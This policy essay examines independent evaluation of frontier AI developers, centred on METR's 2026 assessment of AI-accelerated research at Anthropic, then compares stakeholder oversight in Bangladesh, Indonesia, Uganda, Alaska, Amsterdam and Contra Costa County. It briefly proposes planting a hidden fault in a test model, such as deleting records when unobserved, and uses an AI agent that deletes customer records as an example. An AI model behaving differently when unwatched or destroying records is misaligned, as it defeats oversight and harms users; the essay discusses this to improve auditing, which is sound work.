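METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is an example of evaluation with good access and no fee. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research. If AI is speeding up its own development, new dangers may appear before engineers have built safeguards against them.

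The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) reports that METR got test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees. METR met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers it considered best informed on the subject. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not rerun Anthropic's tests.

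Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. They also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but they were not very confident about this because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more detailed information.

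Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. But when METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tests was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Two honest evaluators could have published very different numbers from the same data, so a Gujarat-style bonus for matching a second reading would make little sense here.

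Other evidence was even weaker. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR collected these answers partly through informal polls on the company's messaging system and treated them as very loose evidence. Employees may work much faster and still have to wait for training runs to finish.

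### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR kept control of its conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

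Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

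This is a fair reason for keeping the details from competitors, but a much weaker one for keeping them from a second evaluator who has promised confidentiality. That evaluator could read all 100 pages, look at the same data and tell the public whether it agreed with METR's conclusion. Currently, someone outside Anthropic who doubts that conclusion has no good way to test it.

### Did access make METR too gentle?

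METR was willing to criticise Anthropic, which had given it access to the private version of a risk report. The public version, from August 2026, said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

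In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it said it was relying on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

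METR (2026) had already said in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It objected to the report's staff survey, partly because of its small sample and the way the company had framed it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. METR had received some of that evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not consider whether the company was right to leave it out.

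These reviews are good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still contradict it. But they did not test METR's independence very hard. Anthropic had invited the investigation, and McCandlish said many of its conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already warned in September about the pace of AI progress. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, and news that its products were improving twice as fast may not deter investors. A harder test would be an embarrassing finding that the company had tried to keep quiet.

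METR's case also shows that removing the fee does not remove the conflict of interest. In the earlier calculation, V was the money a client would bring in. METR gets no money from Anthropic, but it needs access to do this kind of work, so V becomes the value of future access. A company that disliked a report could decline to take part in the next one.

### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Evaluators themselves describe this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's law on registering AI auditors, says evaluators tell her they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". She wonders what they leave unsaid to keep their access and contracts, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told the state Senate much the same.

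None of this proves that any AI evaluator has softened a report. In Gujarat, the researchers measured dishonesty by repeating the auditors' readings. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI evaluators, so the amount of bias in their work is unknown.

In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They urged leading AI companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested that companies give several groups the same access as the company's own safety staff.

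METR's assessment only partly met these standards. METR controlled its conclusions, but a company that can black out most of the best evidence has a large say in what readers learn. Only METR did the assessment, so nobody else with the same access could confirm or dispute its judgement. Letting in several groups would fix that and be the closest thing AI has to a backcheck. But each additional group would expose a company's secrets to more people and occupy scarce evaluators at a time when nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

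### Remedies and their costs

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The pool would be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. If the law required companies to contribute, none could punish a strict evaluator by withholding its fee.

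Paying auditors from a pool would end their financial dependence on the companies they audit, but they would still need those companies to give them access, as METR's position shows. Setting the fee would also be difficult. Gujarat could pay every auditor 45,000 rupees because the audits were alike. A flat fee for AI audits would be too little for an 11-week investigation of a frontier developer and too much for a check on a simple chatbot, so evaluators would have a reason to cut the difficult audits short.

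Having the government assign evaluators, an idea in California's November 2026 plan, goes further because it stops companies from choosing a lenient one. The law would also have to give the assigned evaluator a right to the records and models it needs, or a company could still withhold them from an evaluator it didn't want.

One objection to assignment is that evaluators take a long time to understand a company. METR changed its mind several times over 11 weeks, and a new team every year would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem for financial auditors and suggested assigning them for longer than a year. But the evaluator and the company would then get to know each other well, which would bring back some of the temptation to report favourably. A government might also have favourites, or might prefer not to hear bad news about an important national company. Drawing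 the evaluator by lot from a list of qualified ones would help, if the list were long enough.

Companies may also run tests to reassure the public without much wish to find problems. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that a company assessed only because the law requires it tends to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Gujarat's experience suggests that legal requirements may be worthwhile despite this drawback. Audits there were compulsory and nobody had much faith in them, but pollution still fell once the reports became more truthful.

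Siegel-Singh also wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. Redactions on the scale of Anthropic's would prevent much of that scrutiny. Congress could get around them by subpoenaing the company, a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that thezvi supports. Legislators could then read the full report without publishing it, though they would need advisers who could tell whether METR had interpreted the data well.

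Regulators can also test auditors when nobody knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could ask a developer's engineers to build a hidden fault into a test copy of a model, such as a tendency to delete records when its inputs suggest nobody is watching, and then see which evaluators found it. The known fault would give the regulator something to check the evaluators' work against, as the second reading did for the Gujarat regulator.

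Planted faults would have to resemble natural ones, which is hard when the worst faults may be of a kind nobody has seen. An evaluator that passed every test could still miss a new danger, but one that kept failing would be a poor choice for the next audit. The regulator would also need the developer to cooperate and keep the planted faults secret, and the developer could tip off an evaluator it favoured.

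## Do seats for workers, residents and civil society change safety practice?

An evaluator that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to be lenient that the people a failed safeguard would hurt do not share. This is a good argument for giving those people seats on the bodies that set and check safety rules, but the powers that come with a seat can vary widely.

The retailer whose AI agent deletes customer records could involve its database staff in several ways. It could ask their opinion of the agent without committing to act on it, give them votes on the committee that decides what the agent may delete, pay for an engineer of their choice to test whether the backups work, or sign a contract that lets their union take the company to arbitration if it drops a safeguard. Having one of these powers doesn't give staff the others. Staff with votes but no engineer may approve a worthless test,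 and the company may be free to ignore even an excellent engineer's report.

### The Bangladesh Accord

On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka. A bank and shops on the lower floors stayed shut the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in. The building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. According to *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017), auditors working for clothing brands had visited two of the factories inside shortly before the collapse.

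Within weeks, about 40 brands signed a five-year contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, the contract had 220 brands, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Unions held half the seats on its governing committee. Civil society had a smaller role. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Binding Safety Accords Transform Death Traps into Safe Factories* says the group sat on the committee as a "witness signatory", which meant it could monitor the work but not vote.

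The Accord employed more than 100 engineers. They began with a one-day visual inspection of each building's structure, alongside fire and electrical inspections. If the building looked weak, the factory had to hire a structural engineer for a full assessment. This took about 45 days and usually went through four to six rounds of review before strengthening work could start. The owner and the brands wrote a repair plan with deadlines and a budget. After its chief inspector approved the plan, the Accord published it online with the inspection reports.

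The Bangladesh Accord's engineers then returned to each factory every three or four months. These visits were necessary because about 23% of the repairs that factories reported were missing or inadequate, according to the Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017). The Gujarat experiment needed special backchecks to discover such errors, whereas the Accord routinely checked for them.

The Accord first sent a notice to a factory that fell behind. If the factory still made too little progress, the brands that bought from it had to send a warning, and finally they had to stop buying from all of that supplier's factories. By April 2017 the Accord had begun this procedure against 578 suppliers, of which 192 had done enough to leave the procedure and 71 had lost their customers.

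The unions could also enforce the contract against the brands. In 2016 they brought cases against two of them, administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The unions argued that one brand had not made its factories fix hazards in time. According to the court's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear the claims, and both brands settled before the hearing in March 2018. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and a further $300,000 to a union fund for workers, according to IndustriALL, one of the two federations. The brands' names stayed secret, so that brand faced little embarrassment for breaking the contract. The cases also took up to two years from filing to closure, which is a long time for workers to wait for safety repairs.

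### Repairs and their effects on workers

*Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that by March 2018 the Accord's engineers had found 131,953 hazards and verified repairs to 97,235 of them (74%). The Accord had also found 50 buildings in such danger of collapse that workers needed to leave temporarily. In 2013, 97% of factories had exit gates that managers could lock or pull shut, and five years later nearly all of them had fixed the problem. More expensive work lagged, with 823 factories still lacking fire alarm systems that met the standard. Overall, 1,247 factories were behind schedule.

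The inspection programme cost $11 million a year, or about $6,800 per factory, excluding repairs. Factories paid for most of the repairs while brands were pushing them to lower their prices. Anner found that the price of trousers exported to the United States fell by 13% after Rana Plaza. The unions' seats gave them a say over safety measures such as fire doors, but not over the prices brands paid for clothes.

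A Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in 2020. Its board has 18 seats, six each for brands, unions and factory owners. This cut the unions' share from half to a third, which the law firm Pogust Goodhead (2021) criticized. The brands remain bound by a separate contract with the unions. In June 2026 the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) reported verified repairs for 81% of 156,325 hazards in 1,773 factories. The council changed its method of calculation that year, so the figure doesn't measure progress since 2018.

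Repairs improve safeguards, but they don't show whether workers were better off. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) studied this using six rounds of a national labour survey. It compared garment workers with other workers, in the main garment districts and elsewhere, before and after the collapse, to exclude changes that affected everyone in those districts or garment workers everywhere. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, and wages rose by about 10%.

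This is probably the best estimate for the industry as a whole, but it combines the effects of everything that happened after Rana Plaza, including a 77% rise in the minimum wage. It also depends on the method. An earlier version, which Bossavie, Cho and Heath circulated in 2020, used a different comparison group and found a gain of 0.45 standard deviations, along with a fall in women's wages three years after the collapse. That version's index of working conditions included sick leave, maternity leave and abuse by supervisors as well as injuries and dangers, so it only partly measures safety.

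Nobody can say with much confidence how many deaths the Accord prevented. Disasters on the scale of Rana Plaza would have been rare even without it, and factory fires still happen. In September 2026 a gas cylinder exploded at a textile factory in Ashulia, near Dhaka, and started a fire that claimed several victims.

### The company-led Alliance

In July 2013, a group of mostly North American retailers, including Walmart and Target, set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, demanded repairs and cut off suppliers that refused. But the companies ran it, and they accepted fewer binding duties, for example on helping to pay for repairs. If union seats made factories safer faster, the Accord's factories should have improved faster than the Alliance's.

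| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Brands and unions, half each | Companies |
| Repairs, April 2017 | 77% | 75% |
| Repairs, later figure | 89%, under the 2018 agreement | 93%, December 2018 |
| Cut off | 96 factories by March 2018 | 178 factories by December 2018 |

The Alliance's figures come from NYU Stern (2017) and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). The Accord's later figure comes from the Clean Clothes Campaign, which supports the Accord. The two programmes may have counted repairs differently. The Accord's 77%, for instance, included repairs its engineers had not yet checked. Just Style reported that some factories supplying both groups carried out their repairs under the Accord, so the Accord may be responsible for part of the Alliance's success.

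Expelling a bad factory can also raise a programme's average repair rate without any more repairs. If nine factories fix 93% of their faults and a tenth fixes none, the overall rate is about 84%, and expelling the tenth raises it to 93%. The Alliance seems to have left the factories it expelled out of its final figure.

Even so, the repair rates are not evidence that union seats sped up the work. Both programmes could threaten a factory with the loss of its biggest customers, and that threat may have mattered more than who sat on the committee. But the Alliance might have been less strict if the Accord had not been working nearby.

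The unions made a clearer difference to how long the programme lasted. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and its members planned to hire a local company to monitor their suppliers. The Accord's brands and unions renewed their contract in 2018, 2021 and 2023, and 300 brands had signed the international version by September 2026. Donaghey and Reinecke similarly think that company-led programmes can solve problems well in the short run, but that only programmes with worker representation build the capacity to keep solving them.

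### Worker committees inside the factories

Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* reports a randomised test of worker participation in factories supplying the Alliance's buyers. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees on which workers sit with managers, but many of these committees did little. In 2017 and 2018, Boudreau worked with the Alliance's 29 buyers to enforce the law at a randomly chosen half of 84 factories. The chosen factories received a little training for committee members and six months of close monitoring.

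The factories' committees met more often and carried out more risk assessments. After a few months, the factories scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of physical safety and awareness. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15% to 16%. Recorded injuries rose slightly, mainly minor ones, probably because workers had become more willing to report them. Wages and employment did not fall.

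These gains are modest, and some may have faded. By the last visit, nine or ten months after the start, the difference in physical safety was no longer statistically significant. Nearly all the benefit went to factories that already had good managers. Workers in badly run factories became less satisfied with their jobs, at least at first. The experiment was too small to detect any effect on deaths or severe injuries.

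Boudreau found signs that the committees helped by passing information between workers and managers, but little evidence that they gave workers more bargaining power. If that is how they helped, a seat is useful when workers know something that managers don't and managers are willing to act on it. The buyers' monitoring made managers more willing to act.

*Workers’ Views on Multi-stakeholder Initiatives in Bangladesh*, by Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman, reports similar results from a survey of 1,500 workers that compared factories in either programme with others. Workers in the larger affiliated factories were about 30 percentage points more likely to report a safety committee and 27 points more likely to have had safety training. They were only about five points more likely to call their factory safe, since over 90% of workers elsewhere said so too. Brands may have chosen better factories to begin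 with, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the programmes. Some workers also complained that managers had cut their hours but raised their hourly targets.

### Indonesian roads and Ugandan clinics

In Bangladesh, participation always came with inspections. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tests the two separately in an experiment on more than 600 Indonesian villages, each building a road with public money. It compares government audits with efforts to involve more villagers.

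To find out how much money went missing, Olken estimated what each road had really cost. Engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to measure the rock, sand and gravel in them. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team also built short test roads to learn how much material honest builders normally lose. Olken then compared this estimate with what the village's project leaders said they had spent. On average, about a quarter of the spending was missing.

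In some villages, the government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% and told the project leaders in advance. Missing spending fell by about eight percentage points, but project leaders gave more of the paid work to their relatives.

In other villages, residents received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project leaders accounted for the money. Attendance rose and people raised more problems, but on average the invitations had little effect on missing spending. They did reduce missing wages, since villagers knew whether they had been paid and had a reason to complain if they hadn't. The invitations made no difference to missing materials, because nobody could see how deep the gravel went and each villager could leave the complaining to someone else.

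Some villages also got anonymous comment forms, which reduced missing spending only when schools, rather than neighbourhood heads, handed them out. The heads may have given the forms to people who would not cause trouble. Small details such as who hands out the forms can determine whether participation works. A company that picks which users to consult could also choose people who would not cause trouble.

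A Ugandan experiment on rural clinics seemed much more encouraging. In *Power to the People* (2009), Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson studied 50 clinics. At half of them, local organisations gave villagers a report card on their clinic's performance and held meetings where villagers and staff agreed what each would do to improve it. Villagers then monitored the agreement. A year later, deaths among children under five were 33% lower in the areas with meetings, and clinics there saw about 20% more outpatients.

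Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson tested a very similar programme at 376 clinics and surveyed more than 14,000 households. *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (2019) reports slightly better treatment and happier patients, but no effect on child deaths or on how many people used the clinics. The researchers also found no evidence that monitoring by villagers had caused the improvement in treatment.

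Chance probably explains part of the difference. With only 25 clinics in each group, a few good or bad years can move the average a lot, and a small study tends to produce a statistically significant result only when its estimate is unusually large. Child mortality in Uganda also roughly halved in the decade after 2006, so the later programme had fewer easily preventable deaths to avert. Different organisations ran the later meetings and may have run them less well, although the larger study is better evidence of what a government could expect from a national scheme.

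Neither programme let villagers dismiss a nurse or withhold her pay. The villagers could use information and social pressure, which the larger study suggests do little to improve health when staff answer to someone else.

### The citizens' council at Prince William Sound

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Many people blamed complacency among the oil companies and the officials who monitored them. In response, Congress provided for a permanent citizens' council in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. It took the idea partly from the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland.

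The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council represents towns, Alaska Native groups, fishing and tourism businesses, and environmental organisations. It has no vote on anything the industry does and cannot fine anyone, but it has secure funding. Alyeska, the consortium that runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and its tanker terminal, agreed to pay the council $2 million a year, which later rose to roughly $4 million. The contract lasts as long as oil flows through the pipeline and guarantees the council's independence, so Alyeska can't withdraw the money over a report it dislikes.

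The council spends the money on staff and on studies by outside engineers and scientists, with volunteer committees to guide the work. Its experts have influenced several safeguards:

- **Tugs.** The council helped to sponsor a study of whether the existing tugs could control a disabled tanker, and more powerful ones followed. The 1990 law required two escorts only for loaded single-hulled tankers, so the rule would have lapsed as double-hulled ships replaced them. The council campaigned to keep it, and Congress extended it to double-hulled tankers in 2010.
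- **Ice.** The *Exxon Valdez* had left its usual lane to avoid ice. The council worked with industry and government to put an ice-detecting radar near the reef.
- **Fumes.** Alyeska's research played down the terminal's contribution to benzene, which can cause cancer, in the air of the nearby town. The council's experts disputed this. Federal rules later required controls, and Alyeska began capturing the vapours at two loading berths in 1998.

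In each case Congress, a regulator or Alyeska itself had to agree, so the council can't claim sole credit. The safeguards are better evidence of its influence than the absence of a comparable tanker spill in the Sound since 1989, because such spills were already rare, ships now have double hulls, and less oil passes through the terminal.

### Amsterdam asks welfare recipients about an algorithm

The council that advised Amsterdam on its welfare policy had no comparable resources. Its members included benefit recipients and people who spoke for them. The city consulted the council about Smart Check, a machine-learning model meant to pick out welfare applications that officials should investigate for errors or fraud. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun describe the case in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation published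 in MIT Technology Review.

The city left out obvious sources of discrimination such as nationality, used a type of model whose workings officials could inspect, and tested for bias. An early version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, so engineers reweighted cases in the training data until the difference shrank.

The council opposed the model anyway. Its members feared discrimination, which had ruined thousands of families in an earlier Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, and they objected to treating people who ask for help as suspects. Better training data could ease only the first concern. The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023.

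In the pilot, the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging too many women and Dutch nationals. It was no better than human caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned the project that November, after spending about half a million euros.

The pilot's failure only partly vindicates the council, which had not predicted this particular bias and objected mainly on moral grounds that a pilot could not test. The city deserves credit for taking the measurements and stopping the model because of them. If the council had been able to veto the pilot, Amsterdam would have saved the money and spared some applicants a needless investigation, but nobody would have learned that the correction for bias had failed.

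*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems. Of these, 28% believed their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public in developing it. While 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, 11% had involved any of them. Most companies consulted their users, usually by having them test a prototype after managers had already decided what the system was for.

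The motives were mostly commercial. More than half of respondents involved outsiders to understand the outsiders' needs, and only 11% did so to give the people affected some control. One of the ten interviewees had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and said management cared only about the bad press. Most participants came from an online recruitment site, so the figures may not describe frontier developers. They do suggest that when a company says it consulted stakeholders, it often means it asked its customers what they wanted to buy.

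### Which powers seem to matter

| Group | Vote | Experts | Means of enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions in the Accord | Half the seats | Accord's own engineers | Arbitration against brands, which had to drop unsafe factories | Most hazards repaired |
| Workers on Alliance factory committees | Seats beside managers | None of their own | Buyers' monitoring | Small gains in safety |
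| Indonesian villagers | A say at meetings | None | None | Little average effect on missing money |
| Ugandan villagers | None | Report cards from local organisations | None | Large gains in a small study, no health gains in a large one |
| Prince William Sound council | None | Staff and outside scientists | None of its own | Helped to secure tugs, radar and vapour controls |
| Amsterdam's welfare council | None | None | None | City ran the pilot anyway |

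In these cases, the best results came where participants had access to experts. Engineers could tell the unions whether a wall was sound, and scientists could tell Alaskan residents whether Alyeska's study was reliable. Indonesian villagers had no such help and had to judge a road from its surface. Votes seem less important, since the Alaskan council has none and the Alliance, which gave unions no votes, repaired factories at about the same rate as the Accord. But none of these cases isolates the effect of a vote.

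Enforcement helps most when no one would otherwise act on an expert finding. The Alaskan council did not need powers of its own because Congress and the regulators had some and were prepared to use them. By contrast, outside groups could comment on the draft of the European Union's Code of Practice, but they were not given the share in enforcement that tripartism would require.

These comparisons are rough because the Accord and the Alaskan council both followed notorious disasters. Companies were then desperate to restore their reputations and might have accepted expensive safeguards no matter who asked for them.

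Buyers would also have less leverage under an Accord for frontier AI than brands have in Bangladesh. Thousands of garment factories there compete for orders from a few hundred large brands, so a brand can drop one supplier and find another. In frontier AI, a handful of developers sell to millions of customers. A hospital group that promised its unions to stop using an unsafe model might find no alternative, and losing its business would barely affect the developer. An Accord would work better for hiring software or customer-service agents, because many small suppliers compete to sell them.

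Public repair plans would also need to change. A developer could show a flaw to the union's experts immediately but publish it only after the repair, to avoid helping attackers.

### Legitimacy without power

The research group MSI Integrity spent ten years studying 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives, on subjects from palm oil to internet privacy. *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), the group's report, concludes that the initiatives have failed to hold companies to account or protect people from abuses. Companies usually had too much influence, monitoring was weak, and victims seldom got a remedy. Only 13% of the initiatives had members of affected communities on their governing bodies.

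Critics argue that such bodies achieve little, and that a weak one may do more harm than having none. A company can point to the campaigners on its committee as proof that it takes a problem seriously, and a government can treat the committee as a reason not to pass a law.

Defenders reply that these initiatives mostly exist because governments were already failing to act. Bangladesh had factory safety laws long before Rana Plaza but enforced them weakly. Defenders argue that the realistic alternative to an imperfect initiative is often nothing, and that it is unfair to blame the initiative for lacking the powers of a state. MSI Integrity itself accepts that the initiatives can help build trust and share knowledge.

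Both sides can cite the Accord as evidence. It did much of what MSI Integrity found missing elsewhere, which supports the view that stakeholders' power matters more than their presence. It also came from negotiations between companies and unions rather than from a law. Even under the Accord, workers were represented indirectly, since most Bangladeshi garment workers do not belong to a union.

The dispute is largely about whether a weak initiative delays a stronger one, which is hard to establish because nobody can observe what a government would otherwise have done. The risk is easier to control for a union or campaign group that an AI company invites onto an advisory board. The group can insist on having its own technical adviser and the right to publish its disagreements, and it can resign publicly if the company refuses.

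## Can local authorities enforce engineering rules?

Residents near a dangerous site can also turn to their local government, which may have powers that an advisory council lacks. Contra Costa County, on San Francisco Bay, has sent its own engineers into oil refineries for more than 25 years. New York City makes employers publish bias audits of hiring software. In Austin, Texas, school bus cameras recorded robotaxis passing buses while children were getting on and off, but no local body could take the cars off the road.

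### How Contra Costa County oversees refineries

In the 1990s the county had about one accident a year that killed workers or had a major impact on the community, according to written testimony for a US Senate hearing by Randall L. Sawyer, who ran the county's hazardous materials programmes (Sawyer, 2010). In 1993 an overheated railway tank car released a cloud of sulphuric acid, and more than 20,000 people sought medical help.

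The county passed a "Good Neighbor" ordinance in 1996, and some of the refineries sued. While the case was in court, the county's elected Board of Supervisors brought together executives, union leaders, environmental groups and residents to write a replacement (Contra Costa Health, 2024). The new Industrial Safety Ordinance took effect in January 1999. It applies only outside city boundaries, so Richmond, home to a large Chevron refinery, adopted a matching ordinance in 2001. The county's engineers enforce both ordinances.

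The ordinance covers refineries and chemical plants that handle enough dangerous material to fall under the strictest level of the federal accident-prevention rules. Each plant must:

- send the county a safety plan and update it every three years;
- analyse the hazards of every process and deal with what it finds;
- look for the root causes of any major accident and report them;
- consider safer designs when it builds or changes a process;
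- assess its own safety culture every five years, a duty added in 2006.

Sawyer ranks safeguards in four groups. The best remove the hazard, for example by using water instead of a flammable solvent. Physical features, such as equipment built for higher pressure, rank second. Automatic controls, such as a pump that stops when a tank is nearly full, rank third, and procedures that people have to follow rank last. For the retailer's AI agent, removing its permission to delete records would be in the first group, and having a person approve each deletion would be in the last.

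A plant can reject a safer design as infeasible, but it must explain why. Contra Costa County's *Chapter 450-8 Risk Management*, a draft of the ordinance with its 2014 amendments, requires the company to show that the change would make the process financially unsustainable, not just that it would raise costs or lower profits. In practice, the changes that plants report can be fairly modest. Contra Costa Health Services' *Industrial Safety Ordinance Annual Performance Review and Evaluation Report* (2022) counts ten changes to written procedures at one refinery among the "inherently safer systems" that plants introduced that year.

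### Audits, fees and public comment

County engineers audit each plant at least once every three years. In 2010 the county had six engineers for this work, all with industrial experience, and a refinery audit could take five of them four weeks. The engineers compared the company's policies with its records, interviewed operators and maintenance workers, and inspected the plant. By 2021 the county had eight engineers and about 450 audit questions, according to Cheung (2021), who supervised them.

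An audit of the Chevron refinery shows why the engineers check records as well as policies. After an earlier incident, Chevron decided that its hazard reviews should always cover unusual equipment whose failure could cause a leak, and it recorded this change as made. The auditors read the reviews and found that Chevron had not made the change. The company promised to make it by December 2008.

After an audit, the company has 90 days to respond. The county then publishes its preliminary findings, holds a public meeting on an evening or weekend, and takes comments for 45 days. Anyone can appeal the final decision to the Board of Supervisors, including a resident who thinks it too lenient. The draft ordinance gives county staff reasonable access to any covered part of a plant and makes breaches a minor criminal offence. But another clause makes the county's own duties discretionary, so residents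 would probably find it hard to sue over a missed audit.

The plants fund the programme through fees, and each pays in proportion to its hazard score. The county bases the score on how toxic or flammable the plant's chemicals are, how easily they evaporate, how much the largest tank holds and how close that tank is to the fence. It then multiplies the total by one factor for the plant's complexity and another for its recent accidents.

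Suppose the programme costs $600,000 and three plants score 50, 30 and 20. They pay $300,000, $180,000 and $120,000. If an accident raises the first plant's score to 75, its fee rises to $360,000, and the other two save $60,000 between them. The extra $60,000 is a small penalty for an oil company. The main advantage of the fee is that a plant cannot reduce it by choosing a more lenient inspector. The programme is also cheap. In the 2020–21 fiscal year the county charged about $575,000, and its staff spent about 2,670 hours on the ordinance over roughly the same period, the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs.

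### Did the ordinance reduce accidents?

The county rates major accidents by severity. Level III means a death, serious injuries or major damage. Level II means the accident affected the community, could easily have been worse or was a kind that kept happening at that plant. Level I means little or no harm. The table combines Cheung's count of level III accidents with the entries in Contra Costa Health's *Major Accidents at Chemical/Refinery Plants*, which lists accidents of all levels and includes plants that neither ordinance covers.

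| Period | All major accidents in the county | Level III accidents at plants under the two ordinances |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 12 | 8 |
| 2000–2009 | 41 | 0 |
| 2010–2019 | 13 | 1 |
| 2020–2025 | 6 | At least 2 that seem to qualify |

The first row of the last column counts accidents at plants that the ordinances later covered. Two of those eight accidents happened in early 1999. One was a refinery fire that killed four workers five weeks after the county's ordinance took effect, when plants still had most of a year to submit their first safety plans.

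The jump from 12 accidents to 41 probably reflects the broad definition of a major accident that the ordinance introduced, rather than more dangerous plants. That definition includes some smoky flares and bad smells, while most of the entries from the 1990s are serious fires and releases. Comparing the totals before and after 1999 is therefore almost useless. The level III figures are better evidence, because a death or a wrecked plant is hard to overlook under any definition.

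The fall in level III accidents was almost certainly not luck. If they had continued at one a year, the chance of having no more than one between 2000 and 2020 would have been about one in 60 million. The 1990s may have been unusually bad, since a run of accidents prompted the law. But even if the true rate was one every two years, the chance would have been about one in 3,000.

The county's share of the fall is much harder to establish. California tightened its own accident-prevention programme in 1997, and every covered plant had to file a federal risk-management plan by June 1999, five months after the ordinance took effect. Companies may also have improved because they were ashamed of their record in the 1990s or afraid of lawsuits. All the refineries in the county came under the ordinance or Richmond's version of it, so there was no similar local refinery to compare them with.

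The closest thing to a comparison is a set of leak counts in Cheung's slides. From 2012 to 2019, the county's four refineries had 27 leaks in the most serious class, or 0.84 a year each, roughly a third below the average of about 1.23 for refineries generally. This is encouraging, but companies classify their own leaks, refineries differ in size, and the figures start 13 years after the ordinance did. If these four refineries were already better than average in 1998, the gap is not evidence of the law's effect.

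The county also evaluates its own programme every year and has judged it generously. In 2010 Sawyer told the Senate that the number and severity of accidents had "declined to almost nothing". The 2022 report says that severity had declined "with a few minor irregularities in the trend", which include the Chevron fire.
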